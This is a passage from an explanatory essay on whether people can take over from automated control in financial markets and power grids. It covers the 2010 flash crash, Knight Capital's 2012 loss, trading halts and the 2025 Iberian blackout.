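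This explanation may be wrong. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events from four volatile months and classified 68 per cent as the result of intermarket sweep orders. A trader who uses this kind of order can buy or sell everything available at one exchange, at worse and worse prices, even if other exchanges have better offers further down their books. American rules allow this as long as she also sends orders to match the best price displayed at each of the other exchanges. On this account, market rules caused most of the crashes, which could have happened without algorithms reacting to one another. But the classification identifies only the kind of order that moved the price, not why somebody sent it or why so few offers were available.

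Henrichs and colleagues applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. On one day in January 2021 there were 492, nearly all in American Airlines shares, as traders who had bet against the company were forced to buy. The largest price changes tended to come with small trading volumes, and spreads widened before the events began. Both findings suggest that the main cause was a temporary shortage of offers, which people as well as machines can create by cancelling their orders.

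So the count is good evidence that nobody could have intervened during these events. It is much weaker evidence that algorithms caused them, because a person selling a large holding into a nearly empty market can also move the price in 25 milliseconds.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share and futures prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the fall to a mutual fund that wanted to protect itself against a decline in the shares it held. At 2:32 p.m. the fund started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the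 first 75,000 contracts in the fund's earlier sale of this size, made partly by hand, took more than five hours.

High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts, but they seldom hold more than a few thousand, and at 2:41 they began to sell. Trading volume rose as they sold, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the regulators' executive summary, which describes a "hot-potato" effect in which high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

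CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputes the fund's importance. The fund made less than 5 per cent of the sales during the steepest part of the fall, and more than half of its selling came while prices were rising. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about how the inquiry worked, SEC official Berman (2010) put more weight on how other traders' algorithms reacted to the order. These positions are compatible, since an order can start a chain of reactions without making up much of the selling that follows.

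At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard exists because many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, according to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange's computers completed no trades. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

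In five seconds, a person at a screen can notice that trading has stopped and cancel an order, or perhaps type in a bid, but can't find out what has gone wrong. Algorithms could have revised their orders thousands of times in that period. The regulators' summary records that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, but it doesn't separate the orders that people entered from those that algorithms entered. Most of the orders probably came from algorithms. The human decision that mattered came before that day, when the exchange's staff limited trading in advance by choosing what would trigger a pause and how long it would last.

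CME Group concludes that the pause ended the crash. The timing supports that conclusion, but this was a single event, and the price was so low by then that buyers might have returned without the pause.

The pause did not protect individual shares, many of which fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms' own systems had stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. They saw many kinds of security falling at once and could not tell whether their data were wrong or some disaster had happened. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their securities.

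Berman thought the behaviour of Procter & Gamble's shares was especially telling. By his estimate, $25 million of buying would have stopped their fall when they were down 23 per cent. Nobody stepped in until they were down 36 per cent, and they then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes. People had time to act but too little confidence in what they were seeing. Elsewhere sellers found only stub quotes, which were token offers that market makers posted to satisfy a rule, and some shares in large companies sold for a penny.

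That evening, people at the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator repaired some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 p.m. Flight control has no such option, because a crash cannot be undone. But trades closer to the earlier price, such as those 50 per cent below it, remained binding on the people who had made them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

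Staff at Knight Capital, a large American broker, had far longer than five seconds. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how they used the time. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It was ordinary software that still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.

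From about 8 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that carried the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept sending child orders without tracking whether the customer orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

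Senior staff noticed the large position soon after the opening, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic warnings, did not show each account's limit, and fell behind when volume was high. The trades were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit that nothing enforced. While the router kept trading, technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

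The technicians' guess was reasonable but made things much worse. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, and a person could have done it in a few seconds. But Knight had no written guidance on when to do it. The technicians spent 45 minutes trying to understand the fault while it was still doing harm, which is the danger Wiener had described.

### Limits, switches and halts

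The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. It adopted the *market access rule* in November 2010, and the first requirements took effect in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify the results every year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and checked that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

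A simple control at the router's exit could have compared the number of shares in the child orders with the number in the parent order and stopped the router when the child orders exceeded the parent. Such a check doesn't depend on knowing what has gone wrong, so it works equally well on a router that uses a learned model.

Limits can also be too loose. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

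If the limits fail, a firm or an exchange can use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. The switch does not undo trades the firm has already made. If Knight had used one after five minutes, its staff would still have had a large and risky holding to sell, though much smaller than the one they were left with.

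Other controls apply to every trader at once. Berman compared the flash crash to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits, because firms had paused at different times and by different rules. The SEC first had all exchanges stop trading in a share if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Price bands replaced this rule in 2013. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

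Market-wide halts begin when the S&P 500 index has fallen 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close, and at 20 per cent the market shuts for the day. The first two halts stop share trading for 15 minutes, while CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives 10 minutes for its futures. The exchange also kept very short pauses. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the current version, which lasts a few seconds and rejects the bulk quotes that market makers use to update many options prices together, though traders can still enter individual orders. A person can do little in a few seconds, but in 10 or 15 minutes she can telephone a client, check the news and decide whether to trade.

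### When halts do harm

On August 24, 2015, American share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the price bands stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, according to SEC staff. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Market makers price such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares in it. With some of those shares halted or not yet open, they couldn't calculate what the fund was worth or protect themselves by trading the shares, so they widened their spreads or withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only about 5 per cent. Each halt was sensible for the security concerned, but together the halts removed information that traders needed to price other securities.

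China's experience was worse. In January 2016 its regulators began halting trading for 15 minutes when the main index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and closing the market for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. Falls in the index triggered both measures on January 4, the first day of the new system. On January 7 the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the market opening, and the loss reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulators suspended the system that evening.

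Economists call the likely cause the *magnet effect*. Suppose a trader must race cash by the end of the day and the market is down 4 per cent. She sells now because she won't be able to if trading closes. Others do the same, and their selling brings on the closure they feared. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modelled this behaviour and found that a halt rule can lower prices, make them more volatile as they approach the threshold, and raise the chance of reaching it. The effect doesn't depend on fast machines, and private individuals did most of the trading in Chinese shares.

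The size of the gap between thresholds probably matters. In China only two percentage points separated the first halt from a closure, compared with 13 in the United States. American shares fell 7 per cent on four days in March 2020, but none of those days saw a further fall to 13 per cent in the first hours after trading resumed, whereas China's shares had gone from 5 to 7. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The group was not disinterested, since it included the exchanges that operate the halts, but the contrast with China is hard to dismiss.

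### Slowing the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the problem lies in how exchanges process orders. An exchange normally deals with orders one at a time, as they arrive, so being first by a microsecond can be worth a great deal. They studied brief gaps between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit from exploiting one hardly changed, though firms had to be faster to earn it.

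Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them still has an offer in the market at the old price. That firm sends a message to cancel it while the other nine send messages to accept it. Each message has the same chance of arriving first, so the firm loses nine times out of ten. It charges investors a wider spread to cover these losses.

One proposal is for exchanges to collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Suppose a market maker has offered 1,000 shares at $10.01, and news arrives that makes them worth $10.10. In a continuous market, the fastest buyer gets them at $10.01 and the market maker loses $90. In a batch auction, she will usually have time to cancel before the interval ends. Suppose she doesn't, and three firms each try to buy all 1,000 shares, bidding $10.07, $10.08 and $10.09. At $10.08 two firms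 want to buy a total of 2,000 shares, but at $10.09 only one does, so demand equals the 1,000 shares on offer. The shares sell at $10.09 and the market maker loses only $10. The firms have to compete on price because arriving first no longer helps them.

A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals can still exploit news that arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of an interval. If each interval lasts 100 milliseconds, that is one-thousandth of the time.

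The proposal would be difficult to adopt. If one exchange holds auctions while its competitors trade continuously, traders who want certainty may go to the competitors. If every exchange holds them, their clocks must be synchronised. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of ordinary trading in which reports from different exchanges reached the market-wide record in waves, after varying delays. Critics also point out that spreads are already narrow, so investors may have little to gain. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) tested this with messages from the London Stock Exchange and found that races made up about a fifth of trading in large companies' shares. They estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent, a worthwhile saving, though only a fraction of a cent on most trades.

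Some exchanges use a speed bump. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update certain resting orders before faster traders can trade against them at outdated prices.

Neither design would give people a manual mode, because both delays are shorter than a human reaction. The delays only slow the fastest machines relative to other machines. An auction every few minutes would let people take part directly, but investors would have to wait, and prices could go badly out of date between auctions. Traders have shown little interest in even short waits. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

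### What floor traders still add

The New York Stock Exchange once had an arrangement close to a manual mode. As Golub and colleagues explain, when a share's price moved too far, the exchange stopped automatic trading in it for a fraction of a second to a minute or two. A designated market maker, a firm responsible for keeping trading in that share orderly, could then look for more buyers or sellers before automatic trading resumed. But the same share also traded on other exchanges, which did not have to wait. Price bands that apply to every exchange later replaced this arrangement.

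The exchange closed its floor on March 23, 2020, because of COVID-19, and began to reopen it on May 26. Trading continued electronically in between. This was the reverse of the usual test, because the people were absent rather than the machines.

Markets still worked when the New York trading floor closed, but slightly less well. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared shares listed in New York with similar shares listed elsewhere, and found that the closure widened spreads and made prices less accurate. The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions. They are difficult to measure because the Federal Reserve announced unlimited bond purchases on the day the floor closed. Comparing the two groups removes the effects the announcement had on both, but not any it had on New York shares alone.

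The result fits the work that people on the floor still do. The closing auction happens once a day, involves very large orders, and leaves brokers time to find out who might take the other side. Floor traders help when they have minutes to act, but they did not help with quoting in microseconds, and nothing about the closure suggests they could take it over.

### Learned systems and the market in 2026

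Large language models are too slow for the fastest trading, but smaller neural networks on specialised chips can make a forecast in microseconds. Firms can also train a model overnight and load its results into ordinary software. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, relies heavily on machine learning to forecast prices. In 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type in which a learned system adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade.

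The main American controls in 2026 are still the market access rule, price bands and market-wide halts. They apply to an order whether a person, ordinary software or a learned model produced it. In 2024 the SEC tried to bring more high-frequency firms under its dealer rules, but a federal court struck down the change that November. A 2024 amendment to European law requires exchanges to publish the principles behind their halts. The EU's AI Act does not list trading as a high-risk use.

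Limits on individual firms help less if many firms train similar models on similar data and all sell at once, because each firm may stay within its own limits. That risk is one reason some people propose that central banks respond automatically too.

In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre halted trading in CME Group's futures markets, from share indexes to bonds, Asianet Newsable reported. The outage lasted over ten hours. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it, because it expected a quick repair. Traders could not go back to shouting prices across a pit, because CME had closed most of its futures pits in 2015. Those who held contracts carried the risk until trading resumed.

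## Second-by-second balancing of the power grid

CME's customers could wait ten hours for their market to reopen. A power grid can't pause, because its wires store almost no electricity and generators have to supply whatever customers are using at every moment. Batteries and reservoirs don't change this, since a battery counts as supply while it discharges and as demand while it charges.

When a power station fails, customers keep drawing power. For the first moments, the missing power comes from the motion of the generators still connected. Most large generators contain heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). As the rotors give up energy, they slow down and the frequency of the whole grid falls. Too much supply has the opposite effect. If the frequency falls to about 47.5 Hz, power stations start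 to disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

### Which layers people once worked by hand

Engineers divide balancing into layers by how fast each acts. *Inertia*, the tendency of the spinning rotors to keep spinning, acts immediately and slows the fall in frequency without stopping it. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices with no rotor, so they provide no inertia unless engineers program the inverters to imitate it.

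Within seconds, a governor at each power station detects that the turbine has slowed and opens the steam or water valve in proportion to the drop in speed. The usual setting, called *droop*, is around 4 per cent, which means that a 4 per cent fall in frequency (2 Hz) would move the station from no output to full output. Suppose a 30-gigawatt (GW) grid loses 1.8 GW of generation, and stations that make up a quarter of the grid's capacity have room to respond. They have to raise their output by 24 per cent of their capacity, which takes a drop of 0.48 Hz, so the frequency settles at 49.52 Hz. Governors alone can't bring it back to 50 Hz, because the valves would close again as the frequency recovered.

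Over the next few minutes, a central computer removes the remaining error. It compares the frequency and the flows on lines to neighbouring grids with their planned values, and sends selected stations new targets every few seconds. In dispatch, which works over half-hours and hours, people or software decide which stations should run and how much power each should produce.

People never did the governor's job on a public grid. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in 1788, about a century before the first public power stations, so the electricity industry had them from the start. They did not always work. When Thomas Edison first connected two steam-driven generators at his Pearl Street station in New York in 1882, one engine slowed while the other raced, and then the pattern reversed. Edison and an associate each grabbed a throttle and shut the engines off. Nobody tried to run the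 engines by hand, and Edison instead linked the two governors with a mechanical shaft and later bought different engines.

People did perform the correction over minutes. An operator watched a frequency meter and adjusted the set point of a governor. In 1916 Henry Warren, an American inventor who wanted to sell electric clocks, installed a master clock at a Boston power station to help operators do this more accurately. A pendulum drove one hand and the grid's current drove the other, and the operator adjusted the generators to keep the hands together. If the frequency is 0.1 per cent low, the hands move apart by 3.6 seconds in an hour. Companies began to automate this work in the late 1920s, but the Nordic countries did not introduce central automatic correction until 2013.

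Human operators still do some of the balancing. In January 2021 the continental European grid split in two. ENTSO-E (2021), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, reports that automatic reserves and other fast measures stabilised the frequency in both halves, and manual measures then returned it to 50 Hz.

People handled dispatch for longer than any other part of balancing. Dispatchers telephoned power stations and used tables and special slide rules to work out where the next megawatt (MW) would be cheapest. Computers took over the arithmetic from the 1950s, though in many control rooms people still decide which instructions to send. People balanced grids over minutes and hours for decades, so the common claim that nobody ever balanced a grid by hand is true only of the first seconds.

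### The first seconds

The *swing equation* describes how fast the frequency falls. It uses the inertia constant *H*, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the grid's full output. If the grid's size is *S*, the stored energy is *H* × *S*. Because the energy of a spinning rotor depends on the square of its speed, a 1 per cent fall in frequency releases about 2 per cent of the energy, which is where the 2 in the equation comes from:

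df/dt = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × H × S)

With the same loss of 1.8 GW from 30 GW and *H* at 4 seconds (all the figures in this example are assumptions), the frequency falls by (1.8 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30), or 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz, where European grids typically begin to disconnect customers, in about 2.7 seconds. The rotors hold enough energy to replace the lost power for more than a minute, but they have released only 4 per cent of it by the time the frequency reaches 49 Hz. The rest is unusable because releasing it would lower the frequency too far.

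If *H* is 2 seconds, the frequency falls twice as fast, at 0.75 Hz per second, and reaches 49 Hz in about 1.3 seconds. An *H* of 2 seconds is not extreme. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, said that the Spanish system's inertia before the blackout of April 2025 was above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends.

A person can press a key in a quarter of a second, so she could react before the frequency reached 49 Hz. But she would also have to find out how much power was missing, choose which stations should provide it, and wait for their valves to open. If the replacement power builds up evenly and covers the whole loss after five seconds, the frequency falls to a minimum of about 49.06 Hz when the inertia constant *H* is 4 seconds. When *H* is 2 seconds, the frequency passes 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds, and the replacement power would have to cover the whole loss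 within 2.7 seconds to prevent that.

Batteries can manage this easily, because their inverters can change output in well under a second. A grid with little inertia can therefore be safe if it has enough fast automatic response. Low inertia gives people even less time to act, but people never did this part of the work.

### Cutting customers off

If governors and batteries can't stop the frequency from falling, relays at substations start to disconnect customers. Each relay measures the frequency and opens its circuit breakers when it falls to a preset level. In the example with *H* at 4 seconds, disconnecting 5 per cent of demand at 49 Hz would remove 1.5 GW and leave a shortage of 0.3 GW. The frequency would then fall by only about 0.06 Hz per second, so the governors would have about eight seconds to act before it dropped another 0.5 Hz.

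*Automatic load shedding* cuts power to some districts until the remaining supply can meet demand. People limit it in advance by choosing the frequencies that trigger it and the districts that lose power, because there is no time to make those choices during a shortage.

Automatic load shedding worked in Britain on August 9, 2019, after a lightning strike and the near-simultaneous loss of several generators. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected about 5 per cent of demand. According to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a report by a committee of government, regulator and industry, more than a million customers lost power, and all of them had it back within 45 minutes. Rail delays continued into August 11. Some trains had shut themselves down because of the low frequency, and their drivers couldn't restart them and had to wait for a technician.

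People can shed load themselves only if the grid's frequency falls slowly enough. In Texas in February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations over several hours. Early on February 15, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz (American grids run at 60) for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, more generators could have disconnected. Control-room staff had minutes rather than seconds to act, so they were able to order local companies to cut off customers. The frequency recovered, although millions of people then went without heating for days.

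### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

Load shedding deals with a shortage of power. It did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, because the blackout began with a voltage problem. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, puts the number of people affected at 55 million.

Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Local voltage falls where equipment absorbs reactive power and rises where equipment supplies it. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

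Just after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the Spanish grid. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces the first swing to a possible control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz, in the south-west. A second swing, of a kind already familiar to European operators, followed at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure and connected more lines, reduced Spain's exports and fixed the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. These measures stopped the swings but left Spain's lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.

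Most of the following times come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official investigation's findings. The first entry comes from pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) and the last from Red Eléctrica.

- **12:32:00 to 12:32:48:** Large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW.
- **12:32:57:** A transformer in Granada disconnected, which removed 355 MW of wind and solar power.
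- **12:33:16:** Solar plants in Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW.
- **12:33:17:** Wind and solar plants in five provinces began to disconnect, removing 928 MW.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
- **12:33:24:** The Spanish grid collapsed.

Most of the renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the useful power they produced, whatever the voltage. When they reduced their output, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing any. The Granada transformer alone had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. As *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains, each disconnection raised the voltage at the protective relays of neighbouring plants, and some of those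 plants then disconnected too.

EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, put demand in Spain and Portugal shortly beforehand at 30.7 GW, about the size of the grid in the worked example. But the swing equation would have given little warning, because the peninsula was still connected to the much larger European grid. Its frequency hardly moved at first, and the missing power came in from France. Red Eléctrica reports that these imports peaked at 3,807 MW at 12:33:19.6.

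Two parts of an alternating-current grid can operate together only while their generators' rotors turn nearly in step. When one part falls behind, more power flows to it and helps it catch up. Beyond a certain lag, falling further behind reduces that flow, so the lag grows faster, much as any pitch of the X-29 aircraft's nose would have kept growing without its computers. The Spanish and Portuguese grids passed that point about three seconds after the first plants disconnected in Badajoz.

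The frequency then fell quickly and load shedding began. At 49.5 Hz relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric stations, and at 49 Hz they began to disconnect ordinary customers. This was the correct response to a shortage of power, but removing demand also raises the voltage. Red Eléctrica says the load shedding spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country. The defence plans were designed mainly for falling frequency, as Power Magazine notes in its summary of the final report, and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

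The investigation does not support some commentators' claim that the blackout was caused by a lack of inertia, because solar plants have no rotors. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the investigation's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". More inertia might have provided a few extra seconds, but they would have been little use while plants continued to disconnect. The panel's simulations concern only this event, so they don't show that inertia is unimportant elsewhere.

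The high voltage was too brief to count as a violation under European operators' incident classification, which requires it to last more than 30 seconds. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds.

### What the operators could do

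Nobody in the control room could have stopped the cascade after 12:33:16. It is harder to say whether the operators could have prevented it, because they had been dealing with an unusual situation for half an hour and had several ways to influence the voltage.

Shunt reactors, which lower voltage, were the operators' quickest option. Operators had disconnected some of them during the swings, when voltages were too low, and began to reconnect them by hand, one at a time, at 12:22 as voltages recovered. According to ENTSO-E, reactors with about 58 per cent of the total capacity were connected by 12:32, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica's staff had also asked for another gas-fired power station in the south, which could have controlled voltage continuously but needed an hour and a half to start.

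pv magazine reports that the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing. Some of the relays that disconnected plants measured the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, which could be too high even when the voltage on the transmission grid was acceptable. In Granada, the transmission voltage was below 418 kilovolts (kV) just before the disconnection, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV. An operator who looked at that figure could, like Wiener's supervisor, have had a working switch within reach and no sign that she should use it.

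Some of the decisions that mattered were made earlier. A generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run all day on April 28 became unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) recounts that another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica checked the grid's security and concluded that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Spain also allowed voltages up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little room before plants disconnected. Its rules did not require most renewable plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, although the plants were technically capable of it. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for its regulator to approve new rules.

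In a press release, Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors had operated correctly and were never meant to replace the continuous control that power stations were required to provide. The company was not a neutral party, but the investigation confirmed that some conventional stations had absorbed less reactive power than required. It also listed the manual switching of reactors among the causes. ENTSO-E said that its panel did not intend to assign liability, and the evidence is not enough to blame any single party.

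The panel recommended more automation. It wants grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically, power stations of all kinds to control voltage continuously, and defence plans to respond to fast changes in voltage. This function had a working manual mode, but it was too slow. The proposals would constrain the machines in advance, through lower voltage limits and properly checked relay settings, rather than give people more to do in the last half-minute.

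### Restarting a dead grid

A blackout is safe for the grid's equipment but not for the people who depend on the grid. Relays disconnect generators to protect them from damage, so engineers can use them again. The Iberian blackout stopped trains, put out traffic signals and disrupted telephone networks across much of the peninsula.

Most power stations can't restart by themselves, because they need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still working. Otherwise they need a *black start*, in which staff use a battery or diesel generator to start a station that can run alone, often a hydroelectric one. They send its power along a line to the next station and add customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand close together. This creates an island of working grid. When two islands match in frequency, voltage and timing,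 operators can connect them.

A small island is hard to balance because it has little inertia. Suppose operators connect 10 MW of customers to a 100 MW island with an inertia constant *H* of 4 seconds. Until the governors respond, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second. Connecting the same customers to a 30 GW grid would lower its frequency by only 0.002 Hz per second. Rooftop solar panels may also restart on their own and upset an island that operators have just balanced.

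According to Red Eléctrica, power from France reached a substation at Hernani, in the Basque Country, at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Lines from Morocco helped to restore the south. Operators also tried black starts in several parts of Spain. Power Magazine lists six areas where attempts failed, including Galicia and Andalusia, and neighbouring areas had to supply them. Portugal began with black starts at two stations and reconnected to Spain at 6:36 p.m. Its grid was fully working again at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m. Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand.

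People ran this process by choosing the routes, telephoning power stations and deciding when to connect each block of customers. They could do so because the power was already out, so each step could take minutes. But they still depended on governors to hold the frequency in every island. If all the governors had failed, a crew that could switch every breaker by hand would still have been unable to keep the power on for long.

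The restart was also slower than it needed to be. Voice communications failed at local grid companies and power stations, and some black-start units had trouble starting. The investigation recommended realistic tests of those units at least every three years, joint training, and communications that work for 24 hours without public networks. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and told it to supervise the restart stations more closely. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures following 2025 nationwide*, reports that the regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. A full test would mean blacking out the country, so operators have to test it in parts.

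Britain's grid operator, NESO, says it has prepared its restoration plans thoroughly, with tests and training exercises. That is encouraging, but it is NESO's own assessment, and Britain hasn't had to restart its whole grid.

### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

A blackout in Ukraine ended much sooner because its cause was simpler. On December 23, 2015, attackers who had broken into the computers of three regional electricity companies used the companies' control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. At one company, staff watched the attackers move the cursor across their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power.

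The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies couldn't close the breakers remotely. Instead, the companies sent crews to close them by hand, and the crews restored power to everyone within about six hours. Some of the companies kept operating substations manually for months while they repaired their control systems.

People can switch a substation by hand. A breaker stays open or closed until somebody moves it, so the fault doesn't get worse if a crew needs an hour to drive there. The equipment still had manual controls, and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

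Ukraine's wider grid kept running, and governors at its power stations corrected the frequency as usual, so the crews did not have to balance the grid by hand. The three companies distributed power locally, and the customers who lost power accounted for a small part of national demand. If the attackers had disabled the governors, driving to substations would not have been enough.

### Too many batteries to instruct

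Dispatch is slow enough for people to do, but in Great Britain the task became too large for them. Control-room engineers there adjust the output of power stations at short notice to correct errors in the market's plans. For decades they did this mostly by sending instructions, one at a time, to a fairly small number of large stations. Then investors built large numbers of batteries, each much smaller than a power station.

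Suppose an engineer needs 300 MW for an hour. With a large gas-fired station, she sends one instruction to raise its output and another to lower it. If she uses 30 MW batteries and can instruct each for only 15 minutes at a time, she has to send ten instructions four times, or 40 in all. At 20 seconds each, that takes more than 13 minutes, and she also has to balance the rest of the country during that hour. These numbers are assumptions, but Britain's control room did limit battery instructions to 15 minutes until 2024, because its older systems couldn't determine how much charge each battery held.

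The engineers could still balance the grid, and they often did so by passing over cheap batteries and using large stations that needed fewer instructions. Battery owners complained about these "skips", which cost them income and could raise costs for customers.

In December 2023 the operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that handles many small units together. Engineers still decide how much power the grid needs. They enter the amount, and the software finds a low-cost combination of batteries and other small units that meets the technical limits. The engineers can then send hundreds of instructions at once. The platform is not a learned system; it uses mathematical optimisation, with costs and constraints that people have written down.

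If the platform failed, engineers could return to instructing a few large stations. This manual mode would be more limited because it would leave many batteries unused. It also depends on large stations being available. UKERC reports that on April 22, 2026, sources that count as zero-carbon supplied a record 98.8 per cent of Britain's electricity for half an hour, and NESO wants to run the grid for short periods without any gas. At such times engineers would have fewer large, flexible stations to use. They could start gas-fired stations in advance, but this would defeat part of the batteries' purpose.

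### Learned systems in 2026

None of the automation described so far needs to learn from data. Governors, frequency relays, reactor switches and fixed power-factor controls all follow settings that engineers chose. ENTSO-E's account of the Iberian blackout attributes the cascade to such equipment and to the rules around it, not to AI.

In 2026, learned systems in grid control mostly forecast demand, wind and sunshine, in some cases by learning from satellite images how clouds will move. A bad forecast can leave operators with too little power in reserve, but governors and load shedding still respond to the actual frequency. Operators can also switch to a simpler forecast, or buy more reserves until they trust the learned system again.

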